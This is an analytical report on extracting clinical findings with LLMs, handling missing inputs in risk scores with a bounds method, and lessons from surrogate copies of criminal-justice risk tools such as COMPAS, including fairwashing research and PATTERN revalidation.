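A frontier model can read a doctor's note as written, but a decision tree or points score needs definite values, such as "confusion: no". A clinician or an LLM must first extract these values from the note, which often doesn't contain them. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 notes that Dutch general practitioners wrote about chest infections. In 85.3% of them, the doctor had not recorded whether the patient had chest pain, and in 96.9%, whether the patient was confused. Confusion is one of the five items in CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia.

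When a symptom isn't recorded, treating it as absent would be right for most patients, because doctors tend to write down what is unusual. But the rule would then give a confused patient whom nobody had assessed for confusion the same points as an alert one.

Treating unmentioned findings as absent may do less harm when a model has learned from records with similar gaps. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026), a small LLM extracted 16 findings from emergency reports for a model that predicts appendicitis. For yes-or-no findings, the LLM had to answer "no" if the report didn't mention them. The appendicitis model's AUROC was 0.911 with the better of two sets of prompts, compared with 0.917 and 0.924 when two physicians extracted the findings. The physicians didn't separate absent findings from unreported ones either,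 leaving the field blank for both, so the study doesn't show how much an "unknown" option would have helped. It also tested the predictions on only 68 patients.

Small reading errors add up when a score has many items. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM filled in the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, for 200 patients from 20 Chinese hospitals. The LLM got only 1.7% of the items wrong, but with 38 items per patient, it made 128 errors, about two for every three patients. Agreement with experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the average item but only 0.73 for the final risk category. Some errors came from filling gaps in the records. When one record didn't mention whether the patient could move around, the LLM inferred more than three days in bed from notes about a raised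 and bandaged limb.

Having an LLM read the patient's record and ordinary code calculate the risk score can work better than having the LLM do both. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, tested six LLMs on the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. Average agreement with experts on the risk category was 0.78 when code did the calculation and 0.32 when the LLM did everything. For the scores that the patients' own doctors had documented, agreement was 0.31.

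Part of the improvement came from better instructions, because only the LLMs that worked with the code received expert-written definitions of each item. The experts also assumed that missing laboratory results were normal when they worked out the correct scores, so the study counts answers that make this error as correct.

### Calculating the range of possible scores

Code can check whether the known facts are enough to determine the patient's risk category. Suppose a patient counts as high risk at T points or more. Let S_min be the total if every unknown item gets its lowest possible score, and S_max the total if every unknown item gets its highest.

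| Range of possible totals | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| S_min ≥ T | High risk, whatever the missing facts are |
| S_max < T | Not high risk, whatever the missing facts are |
| S_min < T ≤ S_max | The missing facts could decide it |

Vera Zúñiga calls this the bounds method and gives an example from HEART, the chest-pain score. A patient has 2 points from known facts, but the result of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, is missing. Troponin adds 0 to 2 points, so the total could be from 2 to 4. A total of 2 or 3 means low risk and 4 means moderate risk, so the code prompts for the result. If the known facts add up to 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, so the patient is low risk whatever the result and the code doesn't prompt for it. A doctor might still want the test for other reasons.

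When several facts are missing, the code prompts for one at a time and recalculates after each answer. Suppose a patient has 1 known point, and both troponin and the heart tracing, each worth up to 2 points, are missing. The total could be from 1 to 5. If the tracing is normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3, all low risk, and the code doesn't need to prompt for troponin.

The same method works for decision trees. When a value needed at a fork is missing, the code follows both branches and prompts for the value only if they can lead to different advice. In the invented kidney-drug tree from the start of this report, a patient with an eGFR of 25 gets "avoid" at any age, so a missing age doesn't matter. If a 70-year-old's eGFR is missing, the advice could be "avoid" or "half dose", so the code prompts for the eGFR.

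### The test on 1,200 emergency cases

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested the method in September 2026 on 200 synthetic patients for each of six calculators: the clinical scores HEART, CURB-65, qSOFA (sepsis), PERC and Wells (both for blood clots in the lung), and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note. In exactly half of the cases, the known facts were not enough to determine the category. The LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes and had to support any claim with an exact quotation. If the quotation wasn't in the note, the code changed the fact to unknown.

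The study compared the bounds method with asking about every gap, treating missing facts as normal, and giving the whole task to an agent. The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that could ask questions and run the calculator. A simulated clinician answered the questions. In one condition the answers were always right, although troponin was sometimes not yet available. In the "noisy" condition the clinician couldn't answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly and sometimes gave only a range.

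| | Bounds method | Ask about every gap | LLM agent | Missing = normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 0.92 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Questions that could not change the category | 0% | 48.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Under-triaged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| **Noisy clinician** | | | | |
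| Correct category | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 38.7% |
| Under-triaged | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

With the noisy clinician, treating missing facts as normal had the highest overall accuracy and by far the most under-triage. The study counts declining to answer as an error, and this method seldom has to decline because it rarely asks questions. A hospital that chose a method by overall accuracy could therefore choose the most dangerous one.

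With the ideal clinician, the agent was as accurate as the bounds method and under-triaged no more patients. On messy, end-of-shift-style notes, it chose the right category for 99.8% of patients, compared with 98.6% for the bounds method with Haiku. The difference probably comes from how well the model read the notes, because the bounds method reached 99.5% on the same notes with a different small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The bounds method's main advantages were that it never answered too early and did not need a frontier model for every patient.

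Treating missing facts as normal does more harm when more facts are missing. In further simulations with perfect reading and no adjustment to the share of open cases, this shortcut put 96.4% of patients in the right category when 10% of inputs were missing and 82.4% when half were. The bounds method stayed above 99%, but the number of questions per patient rose from 0.33 to 2.16.

Vera Zúñiga also applied five of the calculators to 584 published case reports of real patients. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category.

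| Calculator | Reports that settle the category | Correct category if missing = normal |
|---|---|---|
| PERC | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | 13% | 22% |
| All | 52% | 69% |

Only about one in five Wells reports had enough information to determine the category, but assuming that everything unmentioned was normal still gave the right answer for four in five, which can make the shortcut seem safe. The same assumption was wrong for most HEART reports. The Cockcroft-Gault figures are less reliable because the benchmark that supplied the correct answers often used a different body weight in the calculation.

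These percentages may not apply to a hospital's own notes. Authors write case reports for publication, not for triage, and the LLM made some mistakes in reading them. The 1,200 synthetic notes were cleaner than real ones, and a model from the same family as the main reader wrote them, which may have made them easier to read. The study also simulated the clinician, so it doesn't show how often busy staff would answer the questions. The difference in under-triage is more convincing than the exact accuracy figures because it appeared with every reader and in every condition.

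### When the default is "no scan"

CDR-Agent (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) is an example of how this shortcut can enter a system that runs sound, published rules. The system has 15 decision rules for injured patients, such as rules for when to order a scan. It picks the rules whose descriptions best match the patient's note, an LLM (GPT-4o) extracts the inputs, and ordinary code runs each rule.

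One of the rules, NEXUS, helps doctors decide whether a patient needs a neck scan. A patient can go without one only if all five warning signs, which include tenderness over the spine and intoxication, are absent. The printed code treats each sign as absent unless the LLM finds it in the note, so a note that mentions none of them produces "imaging not necessary". That reverses the rule's purpose, which is to make a doctor check for all five signs before skipping the scan.

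Xiang and colleagues compared CDR-Agent with the same LLM asked directly.

| Notes | System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 synthetic notes, nothing missing | CDR-Agent | 98.3% | 68.7% |
| 400 synthetic notes, nothing missing | LLM alone | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| 144 real notes | CDR-Agent | 68.3% | 98.3% |
| 144 real notes | LLM alone | 93.6% | 65.2% |

The rules caught more of the injured patients than the LLM did when the notes were complete. On real notes, however, they missed nearly a third of the cases that should have led to a scan, while the LLM missed about one in sixteen. Missing facts are a likely cause. Xiang and colleagues also attribute the system's caution about recommending scans largely to notes that lacked enough information.

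The two tests defined a positive case differently, however. In the synthetic notes it was a patient with a confirmed injury, and in the real notes it was a patient who had received the scan, according to GPT-4o's reading. Doctors sometimes order unnecessary scans, so some of the missed cases may not have been errors. The researchers say that clinicians could fill in missing facts in practice, but their automated tests left out this step, which may be the most important one for safety.

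### Guideline rules with an LLM reader

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues tested how much it matters whether code or an LLM applies a guideline. In their system, MedDEx, an LLM extracts the patient's details, code chooses the branch of the guideline, and the LLM writes the treatment plan. AI coding assistants drafted the rule code from existing guidelines and decision trees, and the researchers reviewed it.

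The lung cancer task was to choose among nine treatment scenarios. Given the same patient details and the correct cancer stage, the code chose the scenario that matched the clinician's plan for 79.9% of patients. With the guideline's rules in its prompt, the LLM matched the plan for 59.5%, and asking it to reason step by step did not help. Most of the difference came from patients whose cancer had spread.

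The code was much less accurate when its inputs were poor. Agreement fell to 67.0% when the system had to work out the stage from the record, and to 24.7% when the code received a free-text patient summary and the LLM's own estimate of the stage. The weak point was reading the record, since the full system got the exact stage right for at most 31.9% of patients, whichever LLM it used.

MedDEx can record some facts as unknown, but the code still has to take a branch. As printed, the rules first check whether a patient with advanced cancer has a mutation that a targeted drug could treat. If the test result is missing, the patient fails that check and can end up in the branch for people without the mutation. The input to the LLM that writes the plan may show that the result is missing, but the LLM still has the wrong branch of the guideline to work from.

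Lu and colleagues did not test a version that declines to decide. They also used small LLMs, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and identified the correct scenario by searching clinicians' plans for keywords. The study is good evidence that code applies a written guideline more consistently than a small LLM does, but weak evidence about frontier models.

### Large models also fill in missing facts

Replacing an LLM with rules would lose less if the LLM often failed to notice missing facts anyway. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 94 short cases based on 16 clinical scores. About a third of the cases included all the facts, another third lacked some but included enough to settle the answer, and the rest lacked facts that could change it. The researchers tested each LLM only on scores it could explain correctly. The table gives results for five of the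 LLMs, with a basic prompt and with one that stressed the danger of mistakes and told the LLM to say "unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Complete, basic prompt | Settled despite gaps, basic prompt | Settled despite gaps, cautious prompt | Not settled, basic prompt | Not settled, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
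| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

The LLMs were nearly perfect when they had complete facts, but with facts missing they often gave a definite answer when they should have declined. In one case, a patient with pancreatitis had normal results for four of the eight items in a severity score, and the other four results were missing. The score classes a case as severe if three results are abnormal. Gemini 3 Pro identified the gaps but rated three abnormal results as unlikely and answered "not met". Of the 125 errors the researchers examined, 102 came from filling in missing facts like this.

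The opposite error also occurred. Because muscle tone was missing from the record, GPT-5.2 declined to say whether a newborn's Apgar score was normal. The known items already added up to 7, which is enough to count as normal, so muscle tone could not have changed the answer.

In Watanabe and colleagues' table, four of the five models improved on unsettled cases without losing accuracy on settled ones. Only the results for Llama 4 Maverick support their conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably causes more needless refusals. With about 30 cases of each kind, small differences could be due to chance.

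Newer systems still answer too readily. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, August 2026) tested 16 AI agents that searched real hospital records to answer 750 clinical questions. Depending on the agent, they gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases where they should have held back, and held back needlessly in 7.3% to 16.5% of the others. One patient with liver failure had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid for infection, a dangerous possible cause of the confusion, so it was impossible to tell from the record whether the staff had checked the likely causes. Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite verdict anyway.

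The agent in Vera Zúñiga's study answered too early much less often, in 0.2% of cases with the ideal clinician. It had a calculator and a list of the inputs, which probably made missing inputs easier to notice. In the liver case, an agent had to know which test should have been in the record.

### What rules can do instead, and what it costs

Asking for a missing fact is the easiest of these behaviours to write into rules. On a checklist with one point per item, a clinician can do it without a computer if the form has a "not known" box beside "yes" and "no". The lowest possible total is the number of "yes" answers, and the highest is that number plus the number of "not known" answers. On the cystic fibrosis checklist, where two points mean high risk, a patient with one "yes" and one "not known" could total one or two, and so needs another test. An ordinary checklist wrongly treats a missing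 fact as normal, because a box left blank for any reason adds no points.

Rules can also abstain by giving "cannot tell" as a third answer, but many patients then get no answer until someone supplies more facts. Without follow-up questions, 48% of the case reports in Vera Zúñiga's study would get no answer, and 87% of those for HEART.

When nobody can supply the missing fact, the rules can refer the patient to a doctor or assume the highest risk still possible. Assuming the highest risk makes more work and may lead to unnecessary tests. With the noisy clinician, it put 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in too high a category. Neither option needs an LLM, whereas the warehouse system passed unfamiliar cases back to its teacher.

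Simple rules only prompt clinicians to look for facts that are among their inputs. The HEART score has no item for recent cocaine use, which can cause chest pain and heart attacks in young people, so completing the score won't prompt a clinician to ask about it. An LLM given the patient's note might flag the omission. Developers could run the LLM on old records, collect the missing facts it flags that the rules don't cover, and have clinicians decide which to add as inputs. Each added input makes the rules longer and is another fact that the record may lack.

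Developers could also train a surrogate to copy the teacher's requests for more information by adding "ask" to its possible answers. The results from *ClinDet-Bench* make this a poor choice when the rules' own inputs are missing, because a faithful surrogate would also copy the teacher's tendency to fill in missing facts. Calculating the range is more reliable and doesn't need a teacher, but it shows only whether the missing facts could change the rules' answer. If a surrogate has lost one of its teacher's alarms, it will still give the wrong answer when the record is complete, and the code won't request more information because no inputs are missing.

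## What has criminal justice learned from copying risk scores?

Researchers have spent years copying the risk scores that US courts and police departments use, often without access to the software. The copies were close when the researchers had every input a score used, and poor when some were missing. Two groups that studied the same secret score drew conflicting conclusions about race. Other researchers deliberately built surrogates that matched a model on about 98% of cases but left out its use of race. Most of the law students who saw those surrogates trusted the model. None of these scores came from an LLM, but a hospital that distils a frontier model could run into the same problems.

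### COMPAS and the *Loomis* case

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses the answers to 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret.

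In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later offences in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises its findings. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness.

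In the same year, Eric Loomis asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to overturn his sentence because the trial judge had considered a COMPAS score. He argued that a defendant can't check the accuracy of a score whose method is a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court ruled that judges may consider the score within certain limits. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* emphasises that the trial judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence, so the score had not decided it. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices also raised concerns about race and noted that Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. The score remained legal to use and its method remained secret, so outsiders who wanted to know how it worked had to reconstruct it.

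### Comparing a copied score with real outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two models on the same records, a surrogate to predict each person's risk score and an outcome model to predict what the person went on to do. Both were generalised additive models, so the researchers could subtract the outcome model's curve for each input from the surrogate's. If being under 25 adds 0.8 to the surrogate's total and 0.5 to the outcome model's, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the secret score treats young people as riskier than their behaviour justifies. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare, because they may split on different inputs in a different order.

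The comparison works only if the score and the outcomes are on similar scales. With the Chicago police score, for example, real risk hardly rose with the score below 350 points but rose steeply above that. Tan and colleagues therefore rescaled the score before fitting the surrogate.

The first tests of the method used two scores whose workings were partly known. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs each, the surrogate model recovered these weights and gave the other inputs no weight.

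The other was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest, which included race and sex. This supports the police's statement but doesn't show that the score treated racial groups alike, because other inputs can reveal a person's race. Tan and colleagues include race in their surrogates to make any such indirect bias visible.

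For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely about the number of earlier offences but differed on three other inputs:

- **Age:** The surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model suggested that the youngest defendants had the highest risk.
- **Race:** The surrogate gave African American defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes justified.
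- **Sex:** The surrogate gave women too high a risk and men too low a risk.

Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination against African Americans. Some groups were also small. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women.

The table shows how closely the surrogates matched the three scores. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

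| Score | Scale | Surrogate's typical error | Random forest's typical error | Outcome model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York weapon formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Chicago Strategic Subject List | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.74 |

A two-point error on COMPAS can move a defendant from low risk (4) to medium (6). If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, predicting the average for everyone would give a typical error of about 2.9, so the surrogate would account for about half of the variation in scores. That is slightly worse than Santana and colleagues' heart-failure trees. The random forest can represent much more complicated patterns but did no better, so the surrogate's simple form was probably not the main problem.

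### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues suspected that ProPublica's data lacked some of the inputs that COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. Suppose a score depends on whether a defendant has a job, which also affects reoffending, but the researchers' data don't include it. The surrogate will then mispredict the scores of people for whom employment matters, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict whether the same people reoffend. The test measures whether the two models' errors are correlated.

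The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the New York and Chicago scores. More data would not have helped much. Adding 3,000 people to the surrogate's training data reduced its typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

The test can detect a missing input only if that input affects both the score and the outcome. If COMPAS gave weight to a question unrelated to reoffending, leaving that question out would make the surrogate less accurate but not the outcome model. The correlation for COMPAS is also weak and could have another cause. For example, both models might make their largest errors on people at medium risk.

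A hospital could use the same test on a decision tree that copies an LLM. The LLM reads the whole note, while the tree uses only a few coded values. If the tree's predictions differ from the LLM's mostly for patients whose outcomes the coded values also predict badly, the LLM may be using something important in the text. Clinicians could read those patients' notes and decide what to add to the tree. If the LLM is responding to something irrelevant, such as the doctor's writing style, the test will probably not reveal it.

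### A reconstruction that reached a different conclusion about race

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected to fitting surrogates to COMPAS with so many inputs missing. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, they had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the parts of the general COMPAS score that don't depend directly on age. If young people tend to answer the missing questions differently, a surrogate will wrongly attribute the effect of those answers to age.

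They tried to isolate the effect of age without the missing answers. According to Northpointe's documentation, only the defendant's age and age at first arrest lower the score. At each age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to every question. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

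The documentation describes a constant effect for each year of age, which would make that edge a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that it bends. The raw score, which Northpointe converts to the 1-to-10 scale, falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Aging from 20 to 30 therefore lowers the raw score more than twice as much as aging from 55 to 65.

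Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what remained. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race to a random forest reduced its typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica had found a racial effect in a regression that treated the effect of age as a straight line, an assumption that Rudin and colleagues consider a mistake.

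The small improvement from adding race is weaker evidence against an effect of race than it looks, because a consistent difference between groups may barely change the overall error. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.2 points with everything else accounted for, adding race would lower the error by about as much as it did here. For a defendant under 33, 0.2 points is equivalent to three or four years of age, which may be a weak effect but isn't zero.

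Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction. Much of their disagreement with Tan and colleagues comes from missing questionnaire items, which each group worked around with different assumptions. A hospital that distils its own model can avoid this problem by saving all of the teacher model's inputs with each output.

Secrecy also makes individual errors harder to correct. Officials denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after an error in his COMPAS inputs. He found the error later but could not show that it had changed his score, because the calculation was secret. With a printed points score, he could have worked out the correct total. Readable rules don't prevent such errors, however. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The court released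 the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial.

### Equal accuracy is not a copy

Some researchers have matched COMPAS's accuracy without using its scores. The CORELS algorithm searches for the short rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty set at 0.005, a rule is included only if it corrects the predictions for at least 0.5% of people. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS lists predicted reoffending correctly for 66.5% of defendants in ProPublica's data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

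The CORELS algorithm learned its lists from outcomes, so they are not surrogates. As with AsymMirai and Mirai, similar accuracy doesn't mean that CORELS and COMPAS flag the same people. Two methods that are right 66.5% and 66.0% of the time could agree on between 32.5% and 99.5% of people. A court that replaced COMPAS with a CORELS list might keep the same accuracy but change the result for many defendants.

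Untrained people predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS too. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions were correct 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. COMPAS's accuracy is therefore easy to match, so a rule list that matches it is not strong evidence that simple rules can match a good model.

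Learning from outcomes did not remove the racial differences either. Both CORELS and COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as likely to reoffend, among those who did reoffend and among those who didn't. Rudin and colleagues found that even a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, because age and race are correlated in the Broward County data.

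### Choosing a surrogate that makes a model look fair

Many different surrogates can match a teacher about equally well, so a company could pick the one that makes its model look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows how, using an imagined company whose customers complain about unfair decisions and demand an explanation. The company keeps using its unfair model but presents a fairer rule list as a description of it.

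Their program, LaundryML, generates many rule lists and looks for those with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the teacher + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the size of the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. With β at zero, the program builds an ordinary surrogate. Raising β narrows the difference at some loss of fidelity.

The researchers used random forests as teachers and generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings. From the lists whose gap was at most half the teacher's, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

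| Data | Groups compared | Teacher's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The surrogate for reoffending differs from its teacher on one defendant in four, so an auditor who checked its fidelity would have a reason to distrust it. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), got better results with weighted sums instead of rule lists. Its surrogates were half as unfair as the teacher, with fidelity above 81% on the reoffending data and above 92% on the income data. Surrogates not designed to mislead had only slightly higher fidelity.

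A fidelity check is a weak defence because a surrogate can shrink the gap between two groups while changing few verdicts. To reduce the gap from 17 points to 8, it has to change the verdicts of 9% of one group. If the groups are the same size, that is 4.5% of everyone, so a surrogate with 95.5% fidelity could in principle do it.

Testing the surrogate on new people doesn't reliably expose the manipulation either. In the 2021 study, the misleading surrogates had similar fidelity and fairness on people whose data wasn't used to build them. Many also agreed closely with models other than the ones they were built to explain. In the income data, one surrogate agreed with its original neural network on 95% of people and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the same misleading explanation.

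The deception works only if the company still uses the teacher to make decisions. If a hospital uses the surrogate instead, its patients get the fairer rules. The hospital could openly use a search like LaundryML's to find, among rules with similar fidelity, the fairest ones or the ones that keep the most alarms. It would mislead people only if it presented the surrogate's fairness as evidence that the teacher is fair.

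### The bail study

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether misleading surrogates affect people's trust. They surveyed 47 law students about 37 pieces of information that a bail model might use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider past jail time and failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the inputs the students wanted. They trained it on the records of about 32,000 defendants, and its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They also built three surrogates of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

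| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly differed between the surrogates, so it can't explain the differences in trust. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss.

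The surrogates could leave out race because other inputs contain much of the same information. If everyone in one district belongs to one racial group and everyone elsewhere belongs to another, a model that decides by race and a surrogate that decides by district will give identical results. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a similar example to prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead.

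This matters even when a hospital uses only the surrogate. In the district example, the surrogate would discriminate exactly as its teacher did, although its rules don't mention race. A committee that checks the rules only for forbidden words would miss the discrimination, so it also needs the number of flags for each group.

### Defences against misleading surrogates

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore a model instead of giving them a single explanation. In a follow-up, six more students could ask for explanations that showed how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest causal explanations, which would show how a verdict changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same. An LLM teacher can be tested this way by running it on records with one attribute swapped.

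Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) propose finding the fairest and least fair surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, one surrogate reveals little about the teacher's fairness, because the company could have chosen one that looks fairer than the teacher. If even the fairest surrogate has a gap close to the teacher's, the company has little room to mislead. The range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data, so fairwashing would be easier on the income data.

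These checks assume that the auditor sees the teacher's real answers, but a company could alter the answers it gives to an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing those answers with a second source, even an imperfect one. In its example, a platform that changed 32% of its answers could pass a fairness test, but its answers conflicted with the second source more often as it changed more of them. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing* that a larger audit reduces, but doesn't eliminate, a company's room to switch to an unfair model afterwards.

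A hospital that builds its own surrogate has an advantage over these auditors because it can keep the teacher's original answers and let outside reviewers compare them with the surrogate's for each patient group. On the same reoffending data, Balagopalan and colleagues found that small trees matched their teachers about equally well for two racial groups, so a surrogate does not necessarily mislead when nobody has designed it to.

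### A points score for bail

Simple rules can also copy human decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton in which small decision trees, each using a few facts, accurately reproduced bail decisions in the UK. But such trees are useful only if the judges they copy decide well.

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) examined 165,000 non-violent cases from a large US city and found that judges' release decisions were inconsistent. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail, while others released only about 50%. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one. A surrogate fitted to these decisions would have learned the inconsistencies too.

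The researchers instead fitted a points score to whether released defendants missed court. They chose two inputs, age and the number of court dates previously missed, and estimated how much each affected the risk. They then scaled these weights so that the largest was 10 and rounded them to whole numbers.

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
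| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. Under this version, a 22-year-old who has missed one court date (12 points) would have to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same history (8 points) would be released.

Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% whom judges released. The share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 inputs did no better. The method also produced simple rules that were often competitive with complex models on 22 data sets unrelated to bail.

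These are estimates from past records, not results from using the rule in court. When the rule would release someone for whom a judge set bail, nobody knows what that person would have done if released, so Jung and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model. If the judges noticed warning signs that the records don't include, those defendants may be riskier than estimated. The researchers tested how much such missing information could affect their results and report that their conclusions held up. Similarly, a hospital can't know what would have happened to the patients it kept overnight if it had sent them home.

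### What annual checks found in US federal prisons

The US federal prison system has used a points score called PATTERN on everyone in its custody since releasing a revised version in January 2020. PATTERN shows what happens to simple rules after deployment, although it isn't a surrogate, because developers fitted it to outcomes. It has separate versions for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. The score affects how soon people leave prison, because eligible prisoners in the two lower-risk categories can earn five more days off for every 30 days of approved activities than those in the two higher ones.

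The law that created PATTERN requires a review every year. The most recent known review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed 35,136 men and 5,157 women for three years after their release. In the table, reoffending means a new arrest. The figures for "any reoffending" also count a return to federal custody.

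| Version | AUROC | Reoffenders rated lower risk | Non-reoffenders rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 0.775 | 30% | 29% |
| Women, any reoffending | 0.776 | 64% | 11% |
| Men, violent reoffending | 0.770 | 22% | 38% |
| Women, violent reoffending | 0.745 | 76% | 7% |

PATTERN ranks men and women equally well by their risk of any reoffending, but it misses more than twice as large a share of the women who reoffend as of the men. About 1,030 of the 1,620 women who reoffended had a lower-risk rating. AUROC measures only the ranking, while the errors also depend on where the developers put the cut-off, so a hospital that compared only AUROC between the sexes would not find this kind of problem. The mistake benefits prisoners, who can leave earlier, but in a triage tool it would leave a sick patient waiting.

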